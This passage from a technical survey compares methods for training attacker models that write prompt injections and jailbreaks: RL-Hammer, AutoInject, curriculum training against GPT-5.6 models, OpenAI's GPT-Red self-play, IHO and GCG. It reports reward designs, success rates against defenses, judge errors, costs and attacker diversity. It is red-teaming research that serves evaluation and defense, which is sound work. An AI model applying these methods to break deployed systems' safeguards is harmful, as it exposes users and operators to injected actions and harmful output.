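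During training, the attacker generated eight attacks for each of 310 cases and repeated this process 40 times, for a total of about 99,000 attacks. Each attack was sent to every training target. The attacker trained on a single machine with Nvidia H200 processors, so queries to commercial models were a large part of the cost.

Wen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty. Even with β at 0.01, the reward leveled off well below where it did without the penalty. This is surprising because a strong attacker should incur only a small penalty. An attacker that wrote only the starting model's successful attacks, in the same proportions, would have a KL divergence of −log p from that model, where p is the starting model's success rate. If p is 1%, the divergence is 4.6 and the penalty is 0.046, against a possible reward of 1. The objective therefore allows much stronger attackers than training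 produced, and the penalty probably lowered the reward by slowing the search through the weights. Removing it didn't turn the attacks into gibberish, but the attacker often settled on one pattern for every goal.

### Rewards for near misses

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, took a different approach with AutoInject, giving the attacker a reward that varies even when every attack fails. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, compares each new suffix with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more effective. The full reward is

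R = a × (attack succeeded) + b × (user's task completed) + c × P(new suffix is better)

The middle term encourages attacks that leave the user's task undisturbed, and an attacker who can't observe that task can omit the term. The weight c changes during training so that the comparison matters early on but doesn't outweigh real successes later.

Chen and colleagues trained AutoInject's attacker, which has 1.5 billion parameters, separately for each pair of user task and attacker goal. AutoInject therefore belongs in the bottom-left cell of the table in the first section, as a network trained for a single input. Training uses at most 260 queries per pair, far fewer than RL-Hammer uses in training, but each new pair requires its own queries. Covering all 949 pairs in AgentDojo would take up to about 247,000 queries.

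On the full benchmark, AutoInject succeeded on 58.0% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48.0% with GPT-4.1 nano and 11.5% with GPT-5 nano. The best human-written attacks succeeded on 23.6%, 20.5% and 1.6%, respectively. On a set of hard cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, AutoInject succeeded on 21.9% and the best human-written attack on 3.1%.

Chen and colleagues measured what the training added on AgentDojo's banking tasks by running the same network with and without updates to its weights.

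| Version of AutoInject | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| No changes to the weights | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| No comparison reward | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

Repeated sampling from an untrained model was almost enough against GPT-4.1 nano. Against GPT-5 nano, training without the comparison reward added 7.6 points, and using the comparisons without training added 2.1. Combining the two added 19.2 points, so the comparisons were useful mainly as a training signal. An evolutionary search based on *The Attacker Moves Second* reached 13.9% with the same generator, comparison model and query budget.

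The weakness of this approach is that the comparison model only estimates which suffix is better. If its estimates don't match what the target is vulnerable to, the attacker will learn to write plausible-looking attacks that don't work, at least until a real success corrects the error.

### A curriculum of harder targets

By 2026, frontier models had become robust enough to defeat the earlier methods. Yin and colleagues trained attackers against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6 Terra. Their attacker, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, received a reward of 1 for a successful injection and 0 for a failure. The training algorithm, PISmith, was designed for rare successes. It replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, which grows as the success rate falls, and gives extra weight to the attacks that work. But PISmith never succeeded against either model,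 so it had no successful attacks to give extra weight to. RL-Hammer's joint training with Llama 3.1 8B also failed completely.

Training the same attacker against a sequence of increasingly robust targets worked. The table shows the share of 560 cases in which at least one of ten attacks succeeded.

| Training targets, in order | Success against Luna | Success against Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model under test | 0.0% | 0.0% |
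| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 1.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano, Luna | 87.5% | – |
| GPT-5 nano, Terra | – | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 nano, Luna, Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

The choice of the first target made a large difference. The attacker trained against GPT-4o-mini learned to contradict the user's request outright, a tactic that robust models are trained to reject. The attacker trained against GPT-5 nano learned a less confrontational tactic that later stages could build on.

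Yin and colleagues begin training an attacker on a new target only once it occasionally succeeds against that target. They checked this for Terra by trying ten attacks on each of 180 tasks. The attacker trained only on GPT-5 nano failed all 1,800 times. After training on Luna as well, it succeeded about 34 times (1.9%), on only 11 of the tasks. That was enough for the next stage of training to raise the success rate to 45.0%.

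The paper doesn't give a total training cost, but its budget did not cover a training stage against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in the family. Without further training, the attacker trained against Terra succeeded on 7.3% of cases against Sol within ten attempts. By the paper's own rule, that success rate should be high enough to begin training against Sol.

### Self-play: GPT-Red

A curriculum depends on finding models of intermediate difficulty. In self-play, the targets get harder on their own because they also learn during training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an internal attacker of the same name, which the company trained this way against a varied group of defending models. The attacker gets a reward for causing a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defenders get a reward for resisting and for completing their original tasks, so they can't do well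 by refusing everything. Each training scenario specifies what counts as success and which text the attacker controls, such as part of a web page or an email.

GPT-Red doesn't have to break a fully trained defender at the start of training, which may be why it avoids the problem that stopped PISmith, though OpenAI doesn't report a test of this. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. Unlike most of the attackers in this section, GPT-Red keeps searching after training. It sends an attack, reads the target's response and tries again, so it combines a trained network with a search on each case.

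OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, and the human attackers broke it in 13%. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each side had, so the success rates may not reflect equal effort. It also gives no figure for the computation used to train GPT-Red, but says it was about as much as for some of its largest post-training runs. Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a finished product.

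OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that Sol now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Yin and colleagues' much smaller attacker, which wasn't trained against Sol, succeeded on 2.9% of single attempts. The two tests used different scenarios and kinds of injection, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But Sol may resist GPT-Red better than it resists other attackers, just as some classifiers trained against an attack network resisted that network better than other attacks.

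### Goals the attacker hasn't trained on

A trained attacker saves computation only if it works on goals outside its training data. Padmakumar and colleagues tested this with an attacker that takes a description of the goal in ordinary language. They trained Qwen3 8B on 15 goals, most of which were to make the target produce insults, threats or other offensive content. They then tested it on six other goals, including writing malware and importing nonexistent software packages.

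For each training goal, a large language model wrote five yes-or-no questions for judging whether a reply had achieved it. A judge model answered the questions to determine the reward, which was 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output without a properly formatted attack. Training raised the average success rate from 33.89% to 85% on familiar goals, but only from 20.87% to 29.35% on unfamiliar ones.

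The smaller gain on unfamiliar goals comes partly from how Padmakumar and colleagues measured success, so it may overstate any failure to generalize. They used a language-model judge for familiar goals, much like the one that provided the reward, but for unfamiliar goals they used programs that search the reply for particular patterns. These programs missed some replies that did contain the requested code. For some goals, the success rate was zero both before and after training because the attacker's instructions had changed the goal into something the program didn't look for.

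The attacker also shows signs of overfitting. Its success on familiar goals was highest after three passes through the training data, but its success on some unfamiliar goals peaked earlier. Padmakumar and colleagues trained another version against Qwen3 8B instead of Gemma 3 12B. That version reached 37.8% on unfamiliar goals even though it did worse in validation on familiar ones.

Other experiments don't change the judge. Chen and colleagues trained RL-Hammer on 114 banking tasks with GPT-5 nano as the target, then tested it on eight cases from four areas. It succeeded on the two banking cases and failed on the other six. Yin and colleagues' attacker did better. They trained it only on tasks involving GitHub, a site for sharing code, and its success rate against Terra within ten attempts was 58.3% on those tasks, 45.0% on everyday tasks and 31.7% on shopping. On AgentDojo, which it hadn't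 seen in training, the rate was 29.9%. The tasks may differ in difficulty, and the GitHub figure includes cases used in training. But the attacker had no success against Terra on AgentDojo before training, so it clearly learned something that works beyond GitHub tasks.

More training can also improve an attacker on tasks that the new training doesn't include. Yin and colleagues took the attacker they had trained on Terra and trained it further against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, again using only the GitHub tasks. Its success rate rose from 25.0% to 74.4% on shopping tasks and from 35.5% to 73.5% on everyday tasks.

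## Which attacker is stronger on the same target

On language models, trained attackers have beaten GCG in most published comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. But GCG is an old direct optimizer, and an untrained language model that searches over ordinary text can beat it too. Some of the apparent benefit of training comes from writing fluent text, and some depends on which judge scores the replies.

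### How IHO trains its attacker

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* introduced IHO and contains the broadest comparison so far. IHO's attacker starts as LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, and writes 32-token prompts. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in using the text on both sides. This suits an attack, which starts from a desired reply and needs a prompt that would come before it.

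The goals come from JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. IHO trains on 60 of them and keeps 40 for testing. Training has six cycles, and each works like this:

1. The attacker writes 15,360 prompts, about 256 per goal.
2. The target replies to each prompt, and an automated judge called StrongREJECT scores each reply from 0 (harmless) to 1.
3. For each goal, the program takes the top 3% of prompts, about eight, and drops any that scored below 0.35. It pairs each of the rest with one of the lowest-scoring prompts.
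4. The attacker trains on these pairs until its average score stops improving.

The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

−log σ( β × [ log(π_w(p⁺) / π_ref(p⁺)) − log(π_w(p⁻) / π_ref(p⁻)) ] )

where p⁺ is the better prompt in a pair, p⁻ is the worse one, π_ref is the untrained attacker, and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the better prompt becomes more likely than it was at the start and the worse one less likely. A larger β keeps the attacker closer to its starting point, like a KL penalty.

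DPO can reuse the same replies for many updates, whereas GRPO needs new replies from the target as the attacker changes. The judge's graded score also helps, because a goal whose best reply scores only 0.4 still yields training pairs. A goal with no reply above 0.35 yields none, so IHO, like reinforcement learning, needs some early partial successes, which it gets from what LLaDA learned in pretraining.

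### IHO against GCG

The table gives success rates on the 40 held-out goals. Each attack had 512 tries per goal, and a try succeeded if StrongREJECT scored the reply above 0.8. PAIR uses a language model with no attack training to write the prompts. Jailbreak-R1 is a language model that other researchers had already trained to write jailbreaks. The detector is a separate model that blocks harmful prompts and replies. GCG can't attack it because GCG needs gradients through the whole system.

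| Target | GCG | AmpleGCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Jailbreak-R1 | Inpainting | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with detector | – | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
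| Circuit breakers with detector | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

IHO did best on every target. Its 15-point lead over GCG on Qwen2.5 7B is fragile because it amounts to only six goals out of 40. On the 60 training goals, where IHO should have an advantage, it led by a single goal (0.87 to 0.85). Its lead on Llama 3 8B is more solid, at 20 points on both sets of goals.

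The strict threshold also matters. If a score of 0.5 counts as a success, GCG and IHO both broke Qwen2.5 7B on every held-out goal. So GCG could always get a somewhat harmful reply from this model, but not always a very harmful one. Against circuit breakers, GCG succeeded on only 3% of goals even at the lower threshold, while IHO succeeded on all of them.

Circuit breakers make a model produce incoherent text when it would otherwise give a harmful answer. This may explain why GCG failed. It optimizes only for a compliant opening, and the rest of the reply can still be nonsense. IHO instead trains on scores for the whole reply.

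A direct optimizer can use whole replies too. *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the compliant opening with a score from a small model that rates how harmful a reply is. Its search changes words in the prompt and keeps the best versions, with no access to the target's weights. On five open-weight models, it succeeded on up to 89.23% of requests according to HarmBench, another automated judge. This shows that IHO's objective doesn't require a trained attacker, so the comparison between IHO and GCG mixes the effect of the objective with the effect of training the attacker. *ECHO* used different requests from IHO's, so its result doesn't show which of those two attacks is stronger.

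The attackers also choose from different sets of prompts. GCG can only add a suffix to the request, while IHO writes the whole prompt. The rule that direct optimization's lead equals the amortization gap minus the search error assumes that both attackers choose from the same set, so it doesn't strictly apply here.

GCG was also not the strongest direct optimizer available. Hu and colleagues' ADC beat it by more than 40 points on Llama 2 7B Chat, and a gain half that large on Llama 3 8B would cancel IHO's 20-point lead. The IHO experiments left out GCG's shared search, which did far better than separate searches in Liao and Sun's tests. They took GCG's 512 tries from roughly the last ten steps of each separate search, so the suffixes probably differed little.

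### Training for one target and attacking another

AmpleGCG, also a trained attacker, was the weakest attack in the table. It had succeeded on nearly every request to Llama 2 7B Chat, which Liao and Sun trained it to attack, but it was not retrained for the new targets and never succeeded on Llama 3 8B. The strict threshold also lowered its score. At a threshold of 0.5, its score on Qwen2.5 7B rises from 0.25 to 0.62, but it still did worse than GCG on both Qwen models and Llama 3 8B.

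IHO's attackers also lost strength when the new target was much more or less robust than the one they had trained on. Between targets of similar robustness, they transferred well. One transferred attacker even beat an attacker trained on the target itself. The target was GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind an undisclosed filter, with 128 tries per goal:

| Attack on GLM-5.3-Flash | Success rate |
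|---|---|
| Jailbreak-R1 | 22.5% |
| Inpainting | 27.5% |
| IHO, trained on GLM-5.3-Flash | 85.0% |
| IHO, trained on Qwen2.5 32B | 92.5% |

The two IHO attackers differ by only three goals. The paper suggests that Qwen is easier to break, so the attacker got more high scores to learn from early in training. That would fit the experience of Yin and colleagues, whose attacker could learn to break a robust model only after training on weaker ones.

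### How much depends on the judge

IHO trains on StrongREJECT's scores, which the main results also use. An attacker trained this way will learn the judge's mistakes along with the target's weaknesses. To check for this, IHO's developers used HarmBench to rescore the replies to IHO and to Inpainting, its untrained counterpart.

| Average over the eight targets | Inpainting | IHO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
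| StrongREJECT | 0.37 | 0.70 | 33 points |
| HarmBench | 0.60 | 0.70 | 10 points |

Most of the gain disappears under HarmBench, a judge that wasn't used in training. This is partly because Inpainting already scored 0.90 or more under HarmBench on the two Qwen models, which left little room for improvement. But there was plenty of room on the model with circuit breakers, and the gain still fell from 47 points to 10. The gains held up better on the two adversarially trained models, at 20 and 25 points. IHO's lead over GCG is based on StrongREJECT alone, because GCG's replies weren't rescored with HarmBench.

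The developers also had one person label replies without knowing which attack or defense had produced them. The StrongREJECT judge's largest error was on Inpainting, the untrained attack, against circuit breakers. It gave a success rate of 36.7%, but the human labels gave 11.7%, so the judge overstated success by 213%. This figure does not apply to IHO.

For the other attacks, the person labeled a sample of the replies that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.8. If a share q of these were really harmful, and a goal had K replies above the threshold, the corrected chance of success on that goal is

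1 − (1 − q)^K

IHO stayed well ahead of Inpainting and Jailbreak-R1 after this correction, but the formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If only 20% of high-scoring replies are really harmful, the formula gives a goal with one high-scoring reply a 20% chance of having a harmful one, and a goal with 20 a 99% chance. If the judge wrongly scores all 20 for the same reason, the true chance could be close to zero. An attacker trained on the judge's scores, such as IHO, produces many high-scoring replies that may well be similar, so the correction could favor it.

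If an attack gets 512 tries per goal and the judge wrongly counts one harmless reply in 1,000 as a success, an attack that never works would appear to succeed on about 40% of goals (1 − 0.999^512).

One score in the paper's own examples is doubtful. The goal was a poem praising the Nazi party, and the target replied with a poem about the resilience of an unnamed party. StrongREJECT scored the reply 0.40, which is too low to count as a success in the main results but high enough to serve as a good example in training.

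Training on average scores can also lower the success rate. When the developers applied IHO's training to PAIR's attacker, its success rate rose on every target they tested except the one with circuit breakers. On that target, the average harm score on held-out goals rose from 0.014 to 0.046, but fewer attacks scored above 0.8. The developers suspect the attacker learned to ask for milder things, which got slightly harmful answers more often.

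### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using four kinds of attack: gradient-based optimization, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and human attackers. The attacks reached success rates above 90% against most of the defenses, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported rates near zero.

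The paper tests each defense with the attacks expected to work best against it, rather than to rank the attacks. It runs GCG against only one defense, Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), which adds text to the prompt to make the model refuse harmful requests. GCG succeeded 96% of the time, and the reinforcement-learning attack 98%. This is the paper's only direct comparison between a gradient-based attack and a trained attacker, and the difference is too small to favor either one, particularly as the paper doesn't give the number of tries for each.

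Nasr and colleagues nevertheless advise against relying on gradients for text. They argue that the number of possible prompts is vast, and that small changes in wording can change a model's behavior greatly and unpredictably. They add that existing automated attacks are slow, need a lot of tuning, and routinely do worse than skilled people. Their 96% result against RPO doesn't support this advice, though RPO may be a weak defense. The success of GCG's successors in *Claudini* is also evidence against it.

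Nasr and colleagues trained their attacker on each case through 32 separate sessions with the defended model. In each session, the attacker made five attempts and received the model's output and a score after each one. GRPO then updated the attacker's weights by comparing the sessions. The paper doesn't say whether the weights were reset before the next case, and it reports no results on cases held back from training. The experiment is therefore closest to the bottom-left cell of the table in the first section, a network trained for a single input. It shows that searching through a network's weights can find strong attacks, but it leaves open the question of amortization, which is whether one trained network can attack many new goals.

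Nasr and colleagues' attacker reached 100% success against circuit breakers, where IHO reached 72% on held-out goals, or 60% according to HarmBench. This gap would be expected if sharing one network across goals weakens attacks, but the two attackers also differed in their starting models, goals and number of tries. Nasr and colleagues' attacker received more information too, because its score included how likely the target was to produce the desired harmful text. This is close to the signal that GCG uses, and a purely black-box attacker like IHO can't measure it.

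The evolutionary search is a form of direct optimization, since it changes the text, not the language model's weights. It succeeded in 96% of cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B and 75% against GPT-5 mini without extra defenses. In 29 scenarios that human attackers also tried, it succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 queries per scenario. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, though hundreds of people could take part. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

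### Fluent text without training

If a trained language model beats GCG, the reason could be its training or its fluent text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) helps to separate the two because it compares GCG with TAP (tree of attacks with pruning), and neither attack trains a network. TAP asks a language model to write several injections, has another model score how the agent responds, keeps the best and asks for improved versions.

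Both attacks were tested on 80 combinations of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo, which uses programs to check whether the agent carried out the attacker's instructions. GPT-5 wrote TAP's injections. In the single-task version, the attack searches separately for each combination. In the universal version, it searches for one text that works on 18 training combinations, then reuses that text on all 80.

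| Attack on Qwen3 4B | Success rate | Time per search |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, single-task | 23.0% | 1.5 hours |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | 21.9 hours |
| TAP, single-task | 44.6% | 0.6 hours |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 2.4 hours |

TAP succeeded almost twice as often as GCG, without access to the target's weights and without any training. So an attack that writes fluent text can beat GCG even if it is a direct search rather than a trained generator. Judge error is also less of a concern here than in the jailbreak comparisons, because AgentDojo's programs determined the final success rates. The model that scored TAP's attempts was often wrong, and only 52.3% of the attacks it predicted would succeed on Qwen3 4B did, but its mistakes could only misdirect the search.

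GCG's gradients don't seem to have helped here. On two of the four groups of tasks, Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random tokens and kept everything else the same. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time, and ordinary GCG about 25%. Part of TAP's lead may therefore come from GCG searching poorly in this setting, and a better token optimizer might have done much better.

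TAP also depends heavily on the model that writes the injections. With GPT-5 mini instead of GPT-5, universal TAP's success rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below universal GCG's. So the attacker has to be capable of finding good strategies, not just writing fluent text. Even with GPT-5 writing the injections, neither version of TAP succeeded more than 5% of the time against a stronger target, GPT-5 itself.

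Measuring what training adds requires comparing the same attacker with and without weight updates. Chen and colleagues did this with AutoInject, whose success rate against GPT-5 nano nearly doubled with updates. AgentDojo's programs also checked this result, so it is better evidence for training than IHO's lead over GCG. But AutoInject trains separately on each case, so the gain comes from searching through the weights, not from amortization. Chen and colleagues also compared AutoInject with GCG and TAP, but they took those figures from Hofer and colleagues instead of running the attacks themselves.

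### When training pays for itself

A trained attacker saves computing time only after T / (c − e) goals, where T is the time to train it, c is the time a direct search takes for one goal, and e is the time the trained attacker takes for one goal. None of the papers reports all three numbers for one experiment, but we can estimate them for IHO. Its six training cycles use 6 × 15,360 = 92,160 tries. On Qwen2.5 7B, writing a prompt, getting the reply and judging it took 1.27 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, so training would take about 33 hours, not counting the updates to the weights. For a new goal, the trained attacker takes 2.3 minutes to write 512 prompts. Both attackers then need 512 replies and judgments, so the time for those cancels out in c − e.

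GCG took about 1.2 hours per goal in Liao and Sun's tests, and at that speed IHO breaks even after 28 goals. Hu and colleagues measured 20.6 minutes per goal, partly because they stopped each search as soon as it succeeded, which raises the break-even point to 107 goals. Both timings are for Llama 2 7B Chat, so the break-even points are rough estimates.

For prompt injections, we can compare the number of queries to the target instead of hours. The attacker in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) used about 19,200 queries to train with GRPO, then had eight tries on each new case. AutoInject uses up to 260 queries per case, so the first attacker would use fewer queries in total after about 76 cases (19,200 / (260 − 8)). RL-Hammer used about 99,000 attacks in training, so with one attempt per case, it would use fewer queries than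 AutoInject after about 380 cases.

| Shared attack | Alternative for each goal | Cost of training or shared search | Cost per goal of the alternative | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG | GCG | 540 hours | 1.2 hours | 450 goals |
| IHO | GCG | 33 hours | 1.2 hours | 28 goals |
| IHO | GCG, stopping at first success | 33 hours | 0.34 hours | 107 goals |
| GRPO attacker with eight tries | AutoInject | 19,200 queries | 260 queries | 76 cases |
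| RL-Hammer | AutoInject | 99,000 queries | 260 queries | 380 cases |
| GCG's shared suffixes | GCG | 6 hours | 1.2 hours | 5 goals |
| Universal GCG on agents | Single-task GCG | 21.9 hours | 1.5 hours | 15 cases |
| Universal TAP | Single-task TAP | 2.4 hours | 0.6 hours | 4 cases |

To break even, AmpleGCG has to attack about as many new goals as GCG searched to produce its training data. The methods in the last three rows, which share a piece of text between goals and involve no training, break even sooner than any trained attacker. A trained attacker therefore has to outperform shared text as well as separate searches, either by succeeding more often or by working on a wider range of goals.

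The calculation also assumes that both approaches succeed equally often, which is rarely true. GCG never broke the model with circuit breakers under the strict threshold, so it would not be the more efficient attack on that model for any number of goals. AmpleGCG's efficiency is likewise no help against Llama 3 8B, where it never succeeded.

Most published comparisons leave training out of the budget. Liao and Sun's times for AmpleGCG exclude training, as do IHO's 512 tries per goal and its 128 tries against GLM-5.3-Flash. IHO had already made about 1,536 tries during training for each of the 60 training goals, while PAIR and Best-of-N had only their 512. But the limit of 512 also leaves out GCG's search, which takes 256,000 evaluations of the target per goal at its usual settings. AutoInject's limit of 260 queries is fairer because it includes training.

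The IHO paper's estimate of computation leaves out GCG's search and IHO's training. It counts only the operations each attack needs to write enough prompts for a 30% success rate, which come to under 10¹⁴ for GCG and 2.4 × 10¹⁴ for IHO. GCG's search for a single goal takes at least 8 × 10¹⁶ operations, even counting only the 20 tokens of the suffix, and writing the prompts for IHO's training takes about 2 × 10¹⁸. The estimate also multiplies the operations for each Jailbreak-R1 prompt by 75, apparently by mistake, since 75 is the number of steps Inpainting takes to fill in its blanks. Without that factor, Jailbreak-R1 would need about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ operations, slightly fewer than IHO.

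## Whether trained attackers are more diverse

When researchers train a language model by rewarding only successful attacks, its attacks on each goal usually become more alike. The trained model may still find a larger number of distinct attacks that work than the model it started from, because the starting model rarely succeeds against a well-defended target. Training methods that also reward variety can produce more diverse attacks, but some of them greatly lower the success rate.

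### Three measures of diversity

Researchers use "diversity" for at least three different quantities:

- **Spread:** how much the attacks on one goal differ from each other. An embedding model turns each attack into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and researchers average the distance over all pairs. Another score, Self-BLEU, measures how many short word sequences the attacks share, so a lower Self-BLEU means more variety.
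- **Strategy variety:** how many tactics the attacker uses across all goals, such as presenting a request as fiction or asking for a translation, and how evenly it uses them.
- **Distinct successes:** how many working attacks remain when researchers group similar ones and count each group once.

An attacker can do well on one of these and badly on another. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) had several attackers each write 1,024 attacks on the small model Qwen2.5 1.5B. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that GRPO builds on. The flow networks and Rainbow Teaming are explained below.

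| Attacker | Success rate | Distinct successes | Average distance | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model prompted with examples, no training | 2.5% | 21 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 | – | – |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 36.8% | 4 | – | – |
| Original flow network | 93.8% | 18 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 3.7% | 33 | 0.79 | 0.29 |

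The 3.7% figure for Rainbow Teaming is based on 38 successes. The paper also gives 66.1%, which looks like a mistake because its text describes the method's success rate as low.

Jailbreak-R1's attacks were the most varied, but Stable-GFlowNet had more distinct successes because far more of its attacks worked. The ranking also depends on the number of tries. In one test, 78 of Jailbreak-R1's 79 successes were distinct, so more tries would probably have found many more distinct ones. PPO succeeded more than 900 times with only three distinct attacks, so more tries would mostly have repeated those three.

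The count also depends on how researchers group the attacks. Kwon and colleagues repeated it with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and excludes isolated points. Jailbreak-R1's count fell from 78 to 8, while the original flow network's rose from 15 to 18, so the two swapped places in the ranking. Stable-GFlowNet ranked first with both grouping methods.

PPO's three distinct successes are also far fewer than the 21 from the untrained model. The target was easy, and 2.5% of the untrained model's attacks already worked. Against GPT-5.6 Terra, Yin and colleagues' attacker had no successes before training, so training could only increase the number. The attackers in this comparison also chose what to ask for, so two "distinct" attacks may use the same tactic to make requests on different topics.

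### Why maximizing success narrows the attacks

Suppose an attacker knows two attacks and starts out equally likely to use either. Attack A works 90% of the time and attack B works 80% of the time. If the attacker's only objective is the highest average success rate, it should always use A, since each use of B is 10 percentage points less likely to succeed.

A KL penalty of weight β softens this. The best share for each attack is then proportional to

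starting probability × e^(success rate / β)

so the ratio of A to B is e^(0.1/β). With β = 0.05, that is e², or about 7.4 to 1. With β = 0.005, it is e²⁰, or almost 500 million to 1. An attacker could also aim to use each attack in proportion to its reward, which gives A a share of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8).

| Objective | Share of A | Share of B | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize success | 100% | 0% | 90.0% |
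| KL penalty, β = 0.005 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 90.0% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 88% | 12% | 88.8% |
| In proportion to reward | 53% | 47% | 85.3% |

Variety lowers average success by less than five points here, but it can lower it much more when there are many poor attacks. With 100 added attacks that each work 1% of the time, sampling in proportion to reward uses them in 37% of tries, and average success falls to 54%. Squaring the rewards first cuts their share to below 1% and brings average success back to 85%, while A and B still get 55% and 44% of tries. Training with the KL penalty of 0.05 also rarely uses the poor attacks. The two approaches are closely related and differ mainly in how strongly they favor better attacks. A KL penalty of weight 1, with the logarithm of the success rate as the reward, has the same optimum as sampling in proportion to starting probability times success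 rate.

GRPO favors A more strongly than the table suggests because it divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. When about 90% of attacks succeed, the standard deviation is about 0.3, which roughly triples the gap between A and B. A penalty of 0.05 then leaves A with over 99%.

The way the attacker learns can narrow the range of attacks further. It learns only from the attacks it writes, so once B becomes rare, there are few chances to reward it. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, point out that neither the success reward nor the KL penalty encourages the attacker to look for new attacks. They found that a larger KL penalty increased diversity but greatly reduced success, since the starting model may be bad at attacking.

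### Success rises while spread falls

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) saw this narrowing in AdvGRPO, a method that trains an attacker with GRPO, either alone or together with a defender. One attacker, trained alone against GPT-4.1, presented almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (November 2026), Tava reproduced the effect with the same attacker model, Qwen2.5 14B, but a different defender, Phi-4-mini. Success was the attacker's only reward, and its KL weight was 0.005. The defender learned to refuse the attacks that had worked. In each of three runs, the attacker received 24 updates and the defender 12. Tava then had the trained attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 goals it hadn't trained on, and divided the spread of these attacks by the spread of the untrained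 attacker's.

| Run | Spread kept | Spread kept, adjusted for length | First-try success before training | First-try success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% | 77% |

The success rates are measured against the original defender, so they don't depend on what the defender learned. The length adjustment accounts for the attacks getting longer during training, since longer attacks tend to have embeddings that are closer together. Length explains some of the lost spread, but not most of it.

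Spread rose before it fell. In run 1 it reached 1.41 times its starting value after one update and stayed above the starting value for eight updates. In run 2 it peaked at 1.66 times its starting value after the second update. Someone who stopped either run after two updates would have concluded that training makes attacks more diverse.

The three runs agree closely, but they all used the same 26 goals, judge and embedding model. Tava also stopped training after seeing that spread had fallen, partly to save money, and stopping at that point makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are.

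The mix of tactics also changed. Hypothetical and fictional framings rose from 14% of successful attacks in the first three rounds to 63% in the last three, while requests for another format, such as a translation or a list, fell from 53% to 16%. Run 3 kept a more even mix, with four tactics at 17% to 32% each, but lost as much spread as the other runs. An attacker can keep using several tactics while its attacks within each tactic become more alike.

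These spread figures include failed attacks, and nearly all attacks failed before training. The three untrained attackers together succeeded 20 times in 624 tries. After training, every attacker achieved each of the 26 goals within eight tries. Counting just one attack per goal, each trained attacker had at least 26 distinct successes, more than the three untrained attackers combined. In this experiment, training therefore reduced spread but increased the number of distinct successes.

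### Where the narrowing begins

One possible cause is that fewer kinds of attack still work as the defender learns to refuse more of them. Tava tested this in a companion study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), by comparing ordinary co-training with one run where the defender never changed and another where the attacker learned at half the usual rate.

| | Co-trained | Fixed defender | Half learning rate |
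|---|---|---|---|
| Spread kept after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Spread kept after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
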